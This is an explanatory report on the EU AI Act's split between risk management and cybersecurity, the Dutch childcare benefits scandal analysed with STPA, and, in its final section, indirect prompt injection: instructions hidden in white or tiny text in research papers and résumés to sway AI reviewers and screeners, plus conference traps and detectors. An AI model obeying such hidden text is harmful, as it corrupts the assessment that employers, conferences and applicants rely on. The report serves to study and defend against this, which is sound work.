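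The duty to report harm depends on whether it was a "serious incident". Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The definition applies whether or not anybody attacked the system.

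Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer who discovers an incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The provider must investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns.

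### Four events at a benefits agency

Suppose a software company sells the invented housing-benefit agency a new system that judges claimants' eligibility. When the system recommends a refusal, a caseworker confirms or overrules it. The system has the same error rates as the old fraud model. It wrongly recommends refusing 4 in 100 eligible irregular earners and 1 in 100 other eligible claimants. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

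| Event | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties | Is it a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased refusal rate | Risk management, checks for bias, accuracy | Impact assessment, monitoring | If it breaches EU law on fundamental rights or seriously harms someone's health |
| Poisoned training set | Cybersecurity, risk management | Monitoring | If the resulting refusals pass the same test |
| Data leak | Cybersecurity, if an attacker extracts data through the system | Mainly duties under data protection law | Possibly, if the AI system's failure caused the leak |
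| Caseworker approves every score | Design for human oversight, risk management | Competent oversight, impact assessment | Only if the resulting decisions do serious harm |

A biased refusal rate falls under several duties, none of which concerns security. Under Article 9, the company should identify the gap between groups as a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights. Under Article 10, on data, it must also have practices for detecting and correcting bias. The accuracy duty helps less because an overall accuracy figure can hide the gap.

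The agency should list irregular earners in its impact assessment. It might also want to check whether they overlap with an ethnic minority, which requires using sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to let deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. The legislators noted that deployers' actions can also cause bias, and that biased eligibility and risk-scoring tools can keep certain groups from public services.

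It is harder to determine whether the gap is a serious incident. If it correlates closely with sex or ethnic origin, it could plausibly breach EU equality law. But irregular wages are not an obvious ground of discrimination, so the company might conclude that it has nothing to report, even though the system has wrongly turned down thousands of people.

An outsider poisons the training data with false records, and the system begins to refuse valid claims from one district. The company's cybersecurity duty expressly covers this attack. Its risk management duty probably applies too, because the poisoned system endangers people's rights when the agency uses it as intended. "Foreseeable misuse" fits less well, since the outsider doesn't use the system.

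Two articles therefore apply to the same harm, Article 15 to the false records and Article 9 to their effect on tenants. If the records came from the agency's own archive, Article 26 requires the agency to keep its input data relevant and representative. But Article 3 defines input data as the data a system uses to produce an output and defines training data separately, so that duty doesn't clearly cover the archive.

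It is less clear whether the cybersecurity duty covers an employee of the software company who poisons the data out of spite. He may not be an "unauthorised third party", because the company gave him access. But the Act's list of attacks includes attempts to manipulate the training data without specifying who makes them, so a regulator could read the duty to cover him, and a cautious provider would assume that it does.

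**A data leak.** Someone obtains the tenants' income records, but every decision stays the same. If an attacker gets them by querying the model until it reveals its training data, that is a confidentiality attack, and the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 applies. If a staff member sends the records to the wrong address, there is no attack and perhaps no failure of the AI system, so the AI Act may add no duty. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies to accidental leaks.

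Some leaks will come under both laws. Privacy is a fundamental right, so a malfunction that exposes records could be a serious incident as well as a breach of personal data. The agency would normally have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and the company up to 15 days to notify the market surveillance authority, but neither notification would show whether the system's decisions were right.

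Caseworkers who approve every score can cause harm even when nobody has broken in and the software works as its makers said it would. The company probably expected caseworkers to catch some mistakes. Suppose it judged the remaining risk acceptable, assuming they would overrule half of the wrongful refusals. With a million claims a year, that would leave about 8,000 wrongful refusals, but if they approve every score, there are 16,000.

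Cybersecurity duties are irrelevant here. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Approving everything may also count as foreseeable misuse if the instructions require caseworkers to examine each file. The agency must choose competent overseers and support them, but it could meet this duty on paper while giving each caseworker only forty seconds per claim. The agency must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it may never measure how often caseworkers disagree with the score if the provider's instructions don't cover this.

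### What compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act proves

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to business software, and some of these products are also high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must have proper processes for handling vulnerabilities, and the declaration of conformity must show that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15.

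This saves the manufacturer from proving the same thing twice. It doesn't cover accuracy and robustness, the other subjects of Article 15, or any duty under Article 9. The software company's declaration of conformity could therefore be correct even if its system still had the same gap between groups.

This is because the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act define risk differently. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC use the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of cybersecurity risk in *prEN 18282*, their draft standard on AI cybersecurity. The definition is the "potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident", and the draft limits it to incidents affecting an AI system. A wrongful refusal by a system that is working normally is not such an incident. The AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, so its definition can include the refusal.

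Harm caused by attacks is a partial exception. According to the AI Act's preamble, an assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should also consider AI-specific attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A manufacturer's assessment should therefore cover tenants who lose their benefit because somebody poisoned the data, but it need not cover those who lose it because of an ordinary error. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the market, so it does not apply to a system that an agency builds purely for its own use.

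### Standards and dates

The AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, with risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The standards that engineers will use therefore keep the division in the law.

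The two most relevant standards were still drafts in early October 2026. In May, CEN and CENELEC submitted both to enquiry, the stage at which national members and others can comment. The first is *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, and the German standards body's page for it (DIN, 2026) gives a public comment period from 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC's listing for the second, on cybersecurity, gave a publication date of 12 January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, in which case they would leave comments for the next version.

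The drafts differ in whose losses they cover. The risk management draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and CEN and CENELEC state that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A note in the cybersecurity draft links risk to threats that "cause harm to an organization", though the draft's introduction says that attacks can also harm people's health, safety or rights. CEN and CENELEC add that the cybersecurity draft does not replace requirements on data, human oversight or fundamental rights. It also leaves out conventional IT security, so a provider who follows it fully could still lose the tenants' records through an unpatched server.

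Late standards were one reason for the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), from the British law firm Lewis Silkin, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to Annex III uses such as benefits, and replaces the original date of 2 August 2026. The second applies to systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Some public bodies may have until 2 August 2030, which FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists as the final deadline for certain systems that public authorities use.

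*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the postponement applies to the first three sections of Chapter III. These contain the rules on which systems are high-risk, as well as Articles 9, 15, 26 and 27. Article 73, on incident reporting, is in another chapter, so it isn't postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and because the rules that classify them don't apply yet, providers probably have little to report before December 2027.

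### Criticisms of the division

Harm caused by attacks falls under both duties, so each team could leave it to the other, as with the 2019 guidelines. The law addresses this by linking the two analyses. When the provider chooses its measures under Article 9, it must consider how all the requirements for high-risk systems interact, including cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC also describe their cybersecurity draft as a source of methods for the overall risk management process, not a separate process. However, the draft's introduction says only that providers "can" consider the security findings in the overall process, and changing this to "must" would strengthen the link.

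*Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Act but groups its concerns differently. It reviews 58 publications and puts privacy, safety and security under one principle, "Protection", with fairness as a separate principle. This grouping may suit designers who want to consider a user's protection as a whole. Separate duties still help regulators, because each duty requires its own evidence.

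Other criticism concerns the distance between the provider and the people affected. The software company may never meet a tenant, yet it decides which risks to her are acceptable. The agency knows her circumstances better, but Article 27 only requires it to describe the risks and its plans for dealing with them, not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Many private deployers don't have to do the assessment, including ordinary companies that use AI to sort job applications. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether the assessment is adequate and argues that AI can affect more than the 23 rights it identifies in the Act.

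*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis of public-sector deployers, offers a reply to this. It treats Article 27 as a minimum, so national authorities may demand a more rigorous assessment before a public body uses a system. They cannot add to the provider's duties, which are uniform across the EU so that products can circulate freely. A country that wants stronger protection against wrongful refusals would therefore have to seek it mainly from its agencies. That seems sensible for a harm that depends so much on payment rules and staffing, but it means tenants in two countries could have different protection when the same software is used.

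Another problem is that the standards will influence what counts as acceptable. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of the process and the range of experts on the committee that writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC say that the enquiry stage is open to all national members and stakeholders and that their faster procedure is exceptional and temporary. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. This is reasonable, since no single error rate could suit both a benefits agency and a hospital. Even so, the software company could decide in advance that wrongly refusing 4 in 100 irregular earners is acceptable, test the system against that figure and pass. The tenants would then have to rely on the agency or the regulator to disagree.

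## Dutch benefits scoring: serious harm with no attacker

For most of the 2010s, Dutch parents who claimed childcare allowance had little hope that a minister or a court would side with them against the tax administration. The administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and demanded their allowances back, often tens of thousands of euros per family. Some parents could no longer pay the rent and lost their homes. In January 2021 the cabinet resigned over the affair. People applying rules caused most of the harm, and it was internal because nobody had broken into the administration's software or altered the parents' claims.

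No single investigation covered the whole affair. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, deals with what ministers and senior officials knew and did. It describes harsh rules but hardly any software. The inquiry's remit left out risk profiles that used nationality because the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was already studying them. The authority published its findings in July 2020 in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concentrates on the risk-scoring model.

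### A benefit that parents received before anyone checked it

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare allowance. The state reimburses between a third and 96 per cent of their childcare costs, with the highest share going to households with the lowest incomes. Parents estimate their own income beforehand, and the tax administration's benefits division pays them an advance, usually before checking the claim. It later calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess.

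This arrangement gets money to families quickly, but it also turns honest mistakes into debts. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a second parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy, said the law had moved large financial risks onto citizens. The law had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when the result was too harsh.

### What the model did

From 2013, the benefits division used a risk classification model to decide which claims its staff should check by hand. It trained the model on a growing set of correct and incorrect claims. The model scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, each worth a number of points on a scorecard.

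Every month the model scored all the claims, and the 100 with the highest scores went to caseworkers. The division said that its staff in principle checked every claim above 0.8, so they may have checked more than 100 in some months. The caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. A foreigner's right to the allowance depends on lawful residence, so the division had good reason to check that. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that none of the model's indicators took account of lawful residence. The division's director said that being foreign raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. The authority still judged the indicator unlawful, because the division could have used data less intrusively, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the unequal treatment.

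The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the government seems to be wrong, because two parents with otherwise identical claims would get different scores if only one was Dutch.

The division removed the indicator in October 2018 because staff who retrained the model found that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was unfair. In July 2017 the administration had told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks, and the director corrected that statement only in April 2019. She and her staff could not document how they had trained the model before March 2016, so the authority could confirm the use of nationality only from that month, although the administration said that use began in 2013.

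Accounts differ somewhat on what happened to a parent immediately after selection. Amnesty says payments were suspended, but its source, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a milder measure. The caseworker could hold back the draft decision, which delayed payment of the new amount, and would usually ask the parent for documents. Once satisfied, the caseworker released the claim and the division paid any arrears. The director said the aim was to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year.

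The model also selected too few claims to explain the scandal by itself. At 100 claims a month, it would have selected about 8,400 claims, from at most that many families, between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Both figures are rough, because the division may have checked more than 100 claims in some months and some of the parents who came forward may not have been victims. Even so, many of the families probably got into trouble some other way.

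### What the rules and the staff did

The worst damage came from what officials called the "all or nothing" approach. If a parent had forgotten to sign the contract with the childcare provider, or had paid her own contribution late or incompletely, the administration could reclaim everything she had received and stop all future payments. The law did not clearly require this, and van Nispen traced the approach partly to Article 26 of the law, which legislators had left open to interpretation.

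Suppose two families each have childcare costs of 12,000 euros a year, and each pays 100 euros too little of its own contribution. The first has a low income and received 96 per cent of the costs, or 11,520 euros. The second has a high income and received a third, or about 4,000 euros. If the administration had adjusted the allowance to the costs each family actually paid, the first would owe 96 euros and the second about 33. Under "all or nothing", each owes its whole allowance, so the poorer family pays nearly three times as much for the same mistake. This gap between income groups would exist even without a model.

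Staff then made the debt harder to repay. If a parent they had marked as a fraudster had received more than 10,000 euros a year or owed more than 3,000, they also labelled her as having acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking whether this was true. Parents with this label could not pay in instalments. According to Amnesty, the administration used the 3,000-euro threshold simply to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Both families in the example would have owed more than that.

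The administration also acted against groups. In what officials called the "80/20" approach, it knowingly risked pursuing law-abiding parents along with the suspects. It also used nationality to choose whom to investigate, separately from the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, it investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Parents who asked which document was missing, or what they had got wrong, often received no answer. Going to court did not help much, because judges kept upholding the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. The parliamentary committee criticised the judges for neglecting their duty to protect individual citizens. It also found that officials had compiled some court files with a particular legal outcome in mind, so that information was late, incomplete or missing.

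The administration had a financial reason to be strict, because it had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This could go wrong even if no official disliked the parents, although Amnesty reports that some officials did refer to Caribbean families as an "Antillean nest".

Van Dam (2020), who chaired the first inquiry, said in his speech *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials could have made other choices at several moments, and so prevented, reduced or repaired the damage.

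### How an earlier fraud changed the view of claimants

The administration did have real adversaries. In what the Dutch press called the Bulgarian fraud, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at a Dutch address and opened bank accounts for them. The group then claimed allowances in their names and kept most of the money, giving them some cash and a trip home. This was easy because the administration paid allowances before checking the claims.

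The government's focus on fraud predates the Bulgarian case, so an overreaction to that case does not explain the whole scandal. The parliamentary committee places the first shift towards tackling fraud in 2009 and a tougher policy in the coalition agreement of 2010. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens dates the growing focus within the benefits division to 2011 and attributes it partly to political choices. It says the Bulgarian fraud reinforced this focus and directed it more towards organised abuse.

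The change in direction mattered because the administration could only look for organisers by looking at families. In 2013 it set up a team to find "facilitators", people who deliberately organise fraud for others, and this team often investigated childcare providers. When it received an alert, it collected data on the parents connected with the case, including their income, date of immigration and up to two nationalities. Staff put the nationalities in a table because they thought a group with the same background might be organised. Sometimes they also looked up the parents' risk scores. The administration insisted that it used the scores only to add information to these cases, not to choose them. Even that use brought a score meant to estimate the chance of an incorrect claim into fraud investigations.

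From July 2013, the division also requested monthly counts of applicants by nationality to spot sudden increases. In an email, an employee asked about a rise in Romanian claims and planned an overview by "ethnicity". The administration later said that the employee had meant nationality, and that an increase had no consequences by itself. The authority could not check how often staff had run these queries because an employee had deleted the results.

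The earlier fraud gave officials a reason to suspect organised groups, but a missing signature cost a family a year's allowance because of how officials and judges read the law. That reading would have hurt parents even if criminals had never targeted the scheme.

### Applying STPA to the case

The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method for complex systems. It treats accidents as failures of control, so it can account for cases where an agency ruins a family even though every official follows the rules. The analyst works through four steps, usually returning to the earlier ones several times.

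The analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as the disregard or violation of something a stakeholder values, so a loss need not be physical. For the childcare allowance, the list might include a family losing its home or income, the state recording an innocent parent as a fraudster, a parent being treated worse because she is foreign, and a parent being unable to get a wrong decision corrected. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that a parent owes far more than she was overpaid and has to pay it at once.

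The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who can control whom. Each controller sends instructions down, receives feedback from below, and acts on its own picture of what is happening, which may be wrong. Here parliament and ministers are at the top, with the courts beside them, and they control the benefits division through laws, budgets and judgments. The division controls the model, the caseworkers and the anti-fraud team, which in turn affect the parents. Feedback returns through objections, court cases, complaints to the ombudsman and the results of manual checks. The manual checks also provide training examples for the model.

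Drawing the feedback channels shows that warnings reached ministers, who did not act on them. The model's error rate would not show this. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry pointed out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of several hundred families. The "all or nothing" approach nevertheless lasted until October 2019.

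**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now asks when each instruction in the diagram would be dangerous to give, to leave out, or to give too early, too late or for too long. According to Rismani and colleagues, a full description names the controller, the action, whether taking or omitting it is dangerous, the circumstances and the hazard. For example, the benefits division demands back a whole year's allowance when the parent can prove most of her costs, which leaves her with a debt much larger than the overpayment. For each unsafe action, the analyst writes a constraint, a rule that would prevent it.

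| Who acts | Unsafe control action | Constraint that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits division | It reclaims the whole allowance when the parent can prove most of her costs. | The division may reclaim only the part to which she had no right. |
| Caseworker | He keeps holding a payment without telling the parent what is missing. | He must name the missing document, and pay after a fixed period unless he has found an error. |
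| Debt collection staff | They refuse a payment plan because the debt exceeds 3,000 euros. | They may refuse only after finding evidence of intent in that parent's file. |
| Anti-fraud team | It investigates everyone of one nationality after an alert about some of them. | It may investigate only people whom the evidence connects to the alert. |
| Model's developers | They let foreign nationality raise a score when it has no bearing on the right to the allowance. | They may use only indicators that bear on entitlement, and must compare wrongful selections between groups. |
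| Ministers | They leave a repayment rule in force after their own officials have called it too harsh. | They must suspend new demands under the rule until they have reviewed it. |

Only the developers' action concerns the model's design. Somebody who examined the software alone could find that one and miss the other five.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out how an unsafe action could arise and lead to a loss. Take the low-income mother from the earlier example. The model gives her claim a high score. The caseworker doesn't know why, so he asks for all her documents and finds that she paid 100 euros too little. The division demands 11,520 euros. Because this is above the threshold, staff label her grossly negligent and refuse instalments. She asks what she did wrong and gets no answer, and a judge then upholds the demand.

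In this scenario, the model correctly flagged her claim, which did contain an error. A more accurate model would have found more parents like her and, with the same penalty, done more harm. She would still owe 11,520 euros if the developers had removed the nationality indicator, but only 96 euros if the division had reclaimed just the overpayment.

A fairer repayment rule would not solve everything, though. Suppose a Dutch parent and a foreign parent both file correct claims, and only the foreign parent's score is high enough for a manual check. She has to gather documents and wait for her money while the Dutch parent gets paid. Neither owes anything in the end, but the system has treated them unequally. To prevent this, the developers have to change the model.

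### Trying the method on other systems

The childcare scandal is easier to analyse with STPA because several investigations have already established what went wrong, whereas an analysis done in advance has to work without such findings, and doing it from outside the agency is harder still. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, using a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses. They chose Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is entitled to welfare. Avola applies rules that people have derived from the law and has no learned model, so it is not an AI decision system in the sense of software that learns, but it raises many of the same difficulties.

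The eight participants were four members of the city's staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. The researchers first drew a map of the system from the register and other documents. Six of the participants then each corrected and extended their own copy in three-hour workshops. The researchers merged the six maps and carried out an STPA.

Each group of participants added different things to the map. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems. People from civil society added ways to complain and asked what the system's incident reports contained. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map, and another said their work started from people rather than systems.

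The researchers developed four loss scenarios. In the first, a caseworker trusts Avola because it supposedly just applies the law, and so misses a mistake caused by outdated records. In the second, the city handles complaints one by one, so nobody sees a pattern or asks the developer to correct it. In the third, the ombudsman cannot answer a citizen because the documents don't explain what the city's "legal tests" of the software involved. In the fourth, campaigners want to go to court but have no evidence about the error rate.

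These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations. But they found a gap in the city's fundamental rights assessment, a kind of study that the EU AI Act will require of many public bodies. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The public register stated only that the city had carried out the assessment, which a citizen would reasonably find reassuring.

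Rismani and colleagues instead asked whether STPA needs changing for systems that learn. They applied it to a linear model that predicts blood infections in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They relied mainly on a published article and one meeting with the developers for the infection model, on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months for the insulin system, and on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators.

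They concluded that the four steps still work, but that analysts need to allow for models that are hard to inspect, act with some independence or produce complicated outputs. How much this matters depends on the model. They turned these lessons into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). In their view, it helps analysts find hazards that arise when several smaller problems combine, take account of social causes, connect each harm to somebody who can prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards after launch.

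The first of these benefits fits the Dutch case well. Advance payments, rough income estimates, an unclear article of law, unexplained scores and a 3,000-euro threshold each look manageable alone, and different people were responsible for them. The evidence for PHASE itself is thinner. It comes largely from the researchers' reflections on using the method, and none of their three cases involves a public body making decisions about citizens. The scandal shows that there were many problems for such an analysis to identify, but not that the administration would have heeded the findings.

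### What a threat model would have found

A security analyst examining the same allowance would start by asking who might attack it. First on the list would be a gang that registers people at false addresses and collects money in their names, as in the Bulgarian fraud. A childcare provider might invent hours or children. A thief might use parents' login details, and the administration treated it as suspicious when someone at one internet address logged in under several citizens' numbers in quick succession. An intruder might steal the records, or a dishonest employee might sell them.

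The analyst would also consider attacks on the model. If a gang learned that distance mattered, it could choose childcare addresses close to the supposed parents' homes. If its false claims were then accepted as correct and entered the training data, the model could learn to score similar claims as low risk. Keeping the indicators secret would make both attacks harder, although a Dutch court later had to decide in the SyRI case how much of this secrecy citizens must accept.

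From this list the analyst could recommend sensible protections, such as verifying identities and bank accounts before the first payment, limiting logins and restricting access to records. She would probably also object to storing unnecessary data, because a thief could steal it. In January 2020, the division's systems still contained a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare allowance, although the division did not need this information. The data protection authority considered that unlawful.

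But she would have no reason to examine the repayment rule, because someone who mistakenly pays 100 euros too little is not attacking the system. She would also leave out the threshold for payment plans, the missing hardship clause and the courts' decisions, since none of them gives an outsider a way to attack the system. She might even see the nationality indicator as a protection, because it was meant to help find incorrect claims.

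Worse, a threat model could make the harm seem justified. A threat model for a benefit has to treat some claimants as possible adversaries, because some of them are. If it is the only analysis, a full repayment demand looks like a deterrent, and an innocent parent who receives one is merely a false alarm. The administration seems to have reasoned roughly this way when it accepted that group investigations would catch law-abiding parents. This doesn't make threat models harmful, but the analyst has to count the harm that a defence does to people who are not attacking.

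A hazard analysis can miss how an attacker might exploit the safeguards it recommends. If a caseworker must pay after a fixed period, someone with a false claim could wait for the deadline and collect the money. The invented housing agency's fallback of paying first has the same loophole. The remedy in both cases is to verify claimants beforehand.

### What the analysis cannot decide

Amsterdam looked for unfairness before putting Smart Check, its system for screening welfare applications, into full use. The city measured the gaps between groups, tried to correct them, ran a pilot and then abandoned the system. In STPA terms, putting a model into use is itself a control action, and Amsterdam kept the option of withholding it. According to Amnesty, the tax administration did not assess the human rights risks at all before it started using its model.

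Such a test might have led the administration to drop the nationality indicator years earlier. It would not have changed the repayment rule, which applied to parents whether the model or a fraud alert had flagged them.

Even a complete hazard analysis depends on choices that the method doesn't make, such as which losses to list. If the tax administration had written the list in 2013, under pressure to recover the costs of its own checks, it might well have put public money lost to fraud first. A competent analyst could then have worked through all four steps and recommended stricter demands, without the procedure giving him any way to notice that he had started from the wrong losses.

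The method also doesn't determine how much loss to accept. Suppose a group investigation covers 100 families and 20 of them are innocent. An analyst can identify stopping an innocent family's allowance as unsafe and estimate how long each family could manage without it. But a constraint that this must never happen would make it almost impossible for the administration to act against a group, and under a looser constraint someone has to decide how often it may happen. Van Dam's committee and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both answered with principles: officials must consider people's individual circumstances, and may not distinguish by nationality without an objective justification. The analyst can only take these legal and political judgments as given.

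The people who normally judge which losses matter were part of the problem. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, a summary of van Nispen's inquiry from February 2024, all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. Parliament adopted the rigid law, ministers kept it in force and judges upheld it. An analyst who consulted any of them might have received the same answer. The argument continues, and a headline of 8 May 2026 on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page refers to a commission that wants to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

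One remedy is to let other people help write the list of losses. De Troya and colleagues argue that what a city documents about its algorithms is partly a political matter, and they ask who has a say in it. Their own study included ombudsmen and campaigners but no welfare claimants. The researchers chose these intermediaries because they have experience acting for citizens and know how to use technical information. That is a reasonable choice for mapping a system, but it leaves out of the decision about which losses count the people who would suffer them, such as a parent who knows how many weeks she can pay the rent without the allowance.

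## Hidden instructions in documents that AI systems assess: an attack from outside

The Dutch tax administration ruined families although nobody had attacked its software. When conferences and employers use AI to assess documents, the people being assessed can attack the software through the documents themselves. A large language model receives a research paper or job application as text, alongside instructions from the operator (whoever runs the system). If the document also contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is indirect when the instruction arrives in material the system processes rather than in a message from its user.

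### Research papers

Scientific journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers advise on whether to accept a submission. Some of these reviewers give the paper to a chatbot. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported on 1 July 2025 that authors were hiding messages to such chatbots in their papers, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). Nikkei had found 17 such papers from 14 universities in eight countries, according to Price's *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (2025). All were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. The messages were usually in white or tiny text, which software extracts but people overlook. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* traces the practice to a November 2024 social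 media post in which a researcher at the chip maker Nvidia suggested it as protection against harsh AI reviews.

Universities disagreed about how serious this was. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called it unacceptable and promised to withdraw a paper, while Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI, The Decoder reported. Among publishers, Springer Nature allowed some use of AI in peer review and Elsevier prohibited it.

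ICLR, a large machine learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, as Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. ICML, another large conference in the field, used hidden instructions itself to catch reviewers misusing AI. Its organisers hid text in every submission that would make a chatbot include certain phrases in its review. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that they caught hundreds of reviewers. ICML requires authors to review other submissions, so it could punish these reviewers by rejecting their own papers. About 2 per cent of authors had papers rejected this way, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

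NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, set a similar trap. One of its reviewers, Sören Auer, noticed the hidden text in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added it. He changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper.

In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics journal paper containing a hidden instruction. The publisher said the authors had confirmed adding it to a revised version of the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). People have also tried hiding instructions in court filings, and in August 2026 Techdirt described a plaintiff who had tried this.

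### Job applications

The best evidence on job applications comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, in which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the databases of hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They flagged 2,030, about 1 per cent, for hidden text. In the dataset with the longer history, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in late 2025.

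More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Their hidden text listed skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some applicants hid such text in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, so they were presumably trying to fool older software that counts keywords.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1 per cent figure a lower bound because their detector may have missed cases. But they also estimate that 14 per cent of the résumés it flags are wrongly flagged, which would make the figure too high. To look for missed cases, they checked 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. This offers limited reassurance because the sample was small. If 3 per cent of the cleared résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

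hireEZ responded by building both of the study's detectors into its products. One looks for text that is too small or too faint to see and asks a language model whether it is an attempt at manipulation. The other compares an image of each page with the text that software extracts from it.

### Building the threat model

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, has a language model rank them, and interviews the top 100. In this employer's threat model, the ranking is what needs protecting. An applicant who hides instructions in her application wants to corrupt the model's evaluation. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) contrasts this attack with jailbreaking, which aims to make a model produce forbidden content. The applicant steals no data, and the software keeps running normally.

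In hiring, the attacker is the applicant. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) treats the employer as trusted and every candidate as untrusted, because candidates benefit from a good score. This is reasonable for hiring but harder to apply to peer review, where a reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot is an insider breaking the rules. The conference may not know that software is helping to make its decisions, in which case it won't have analysed the safety of that software.

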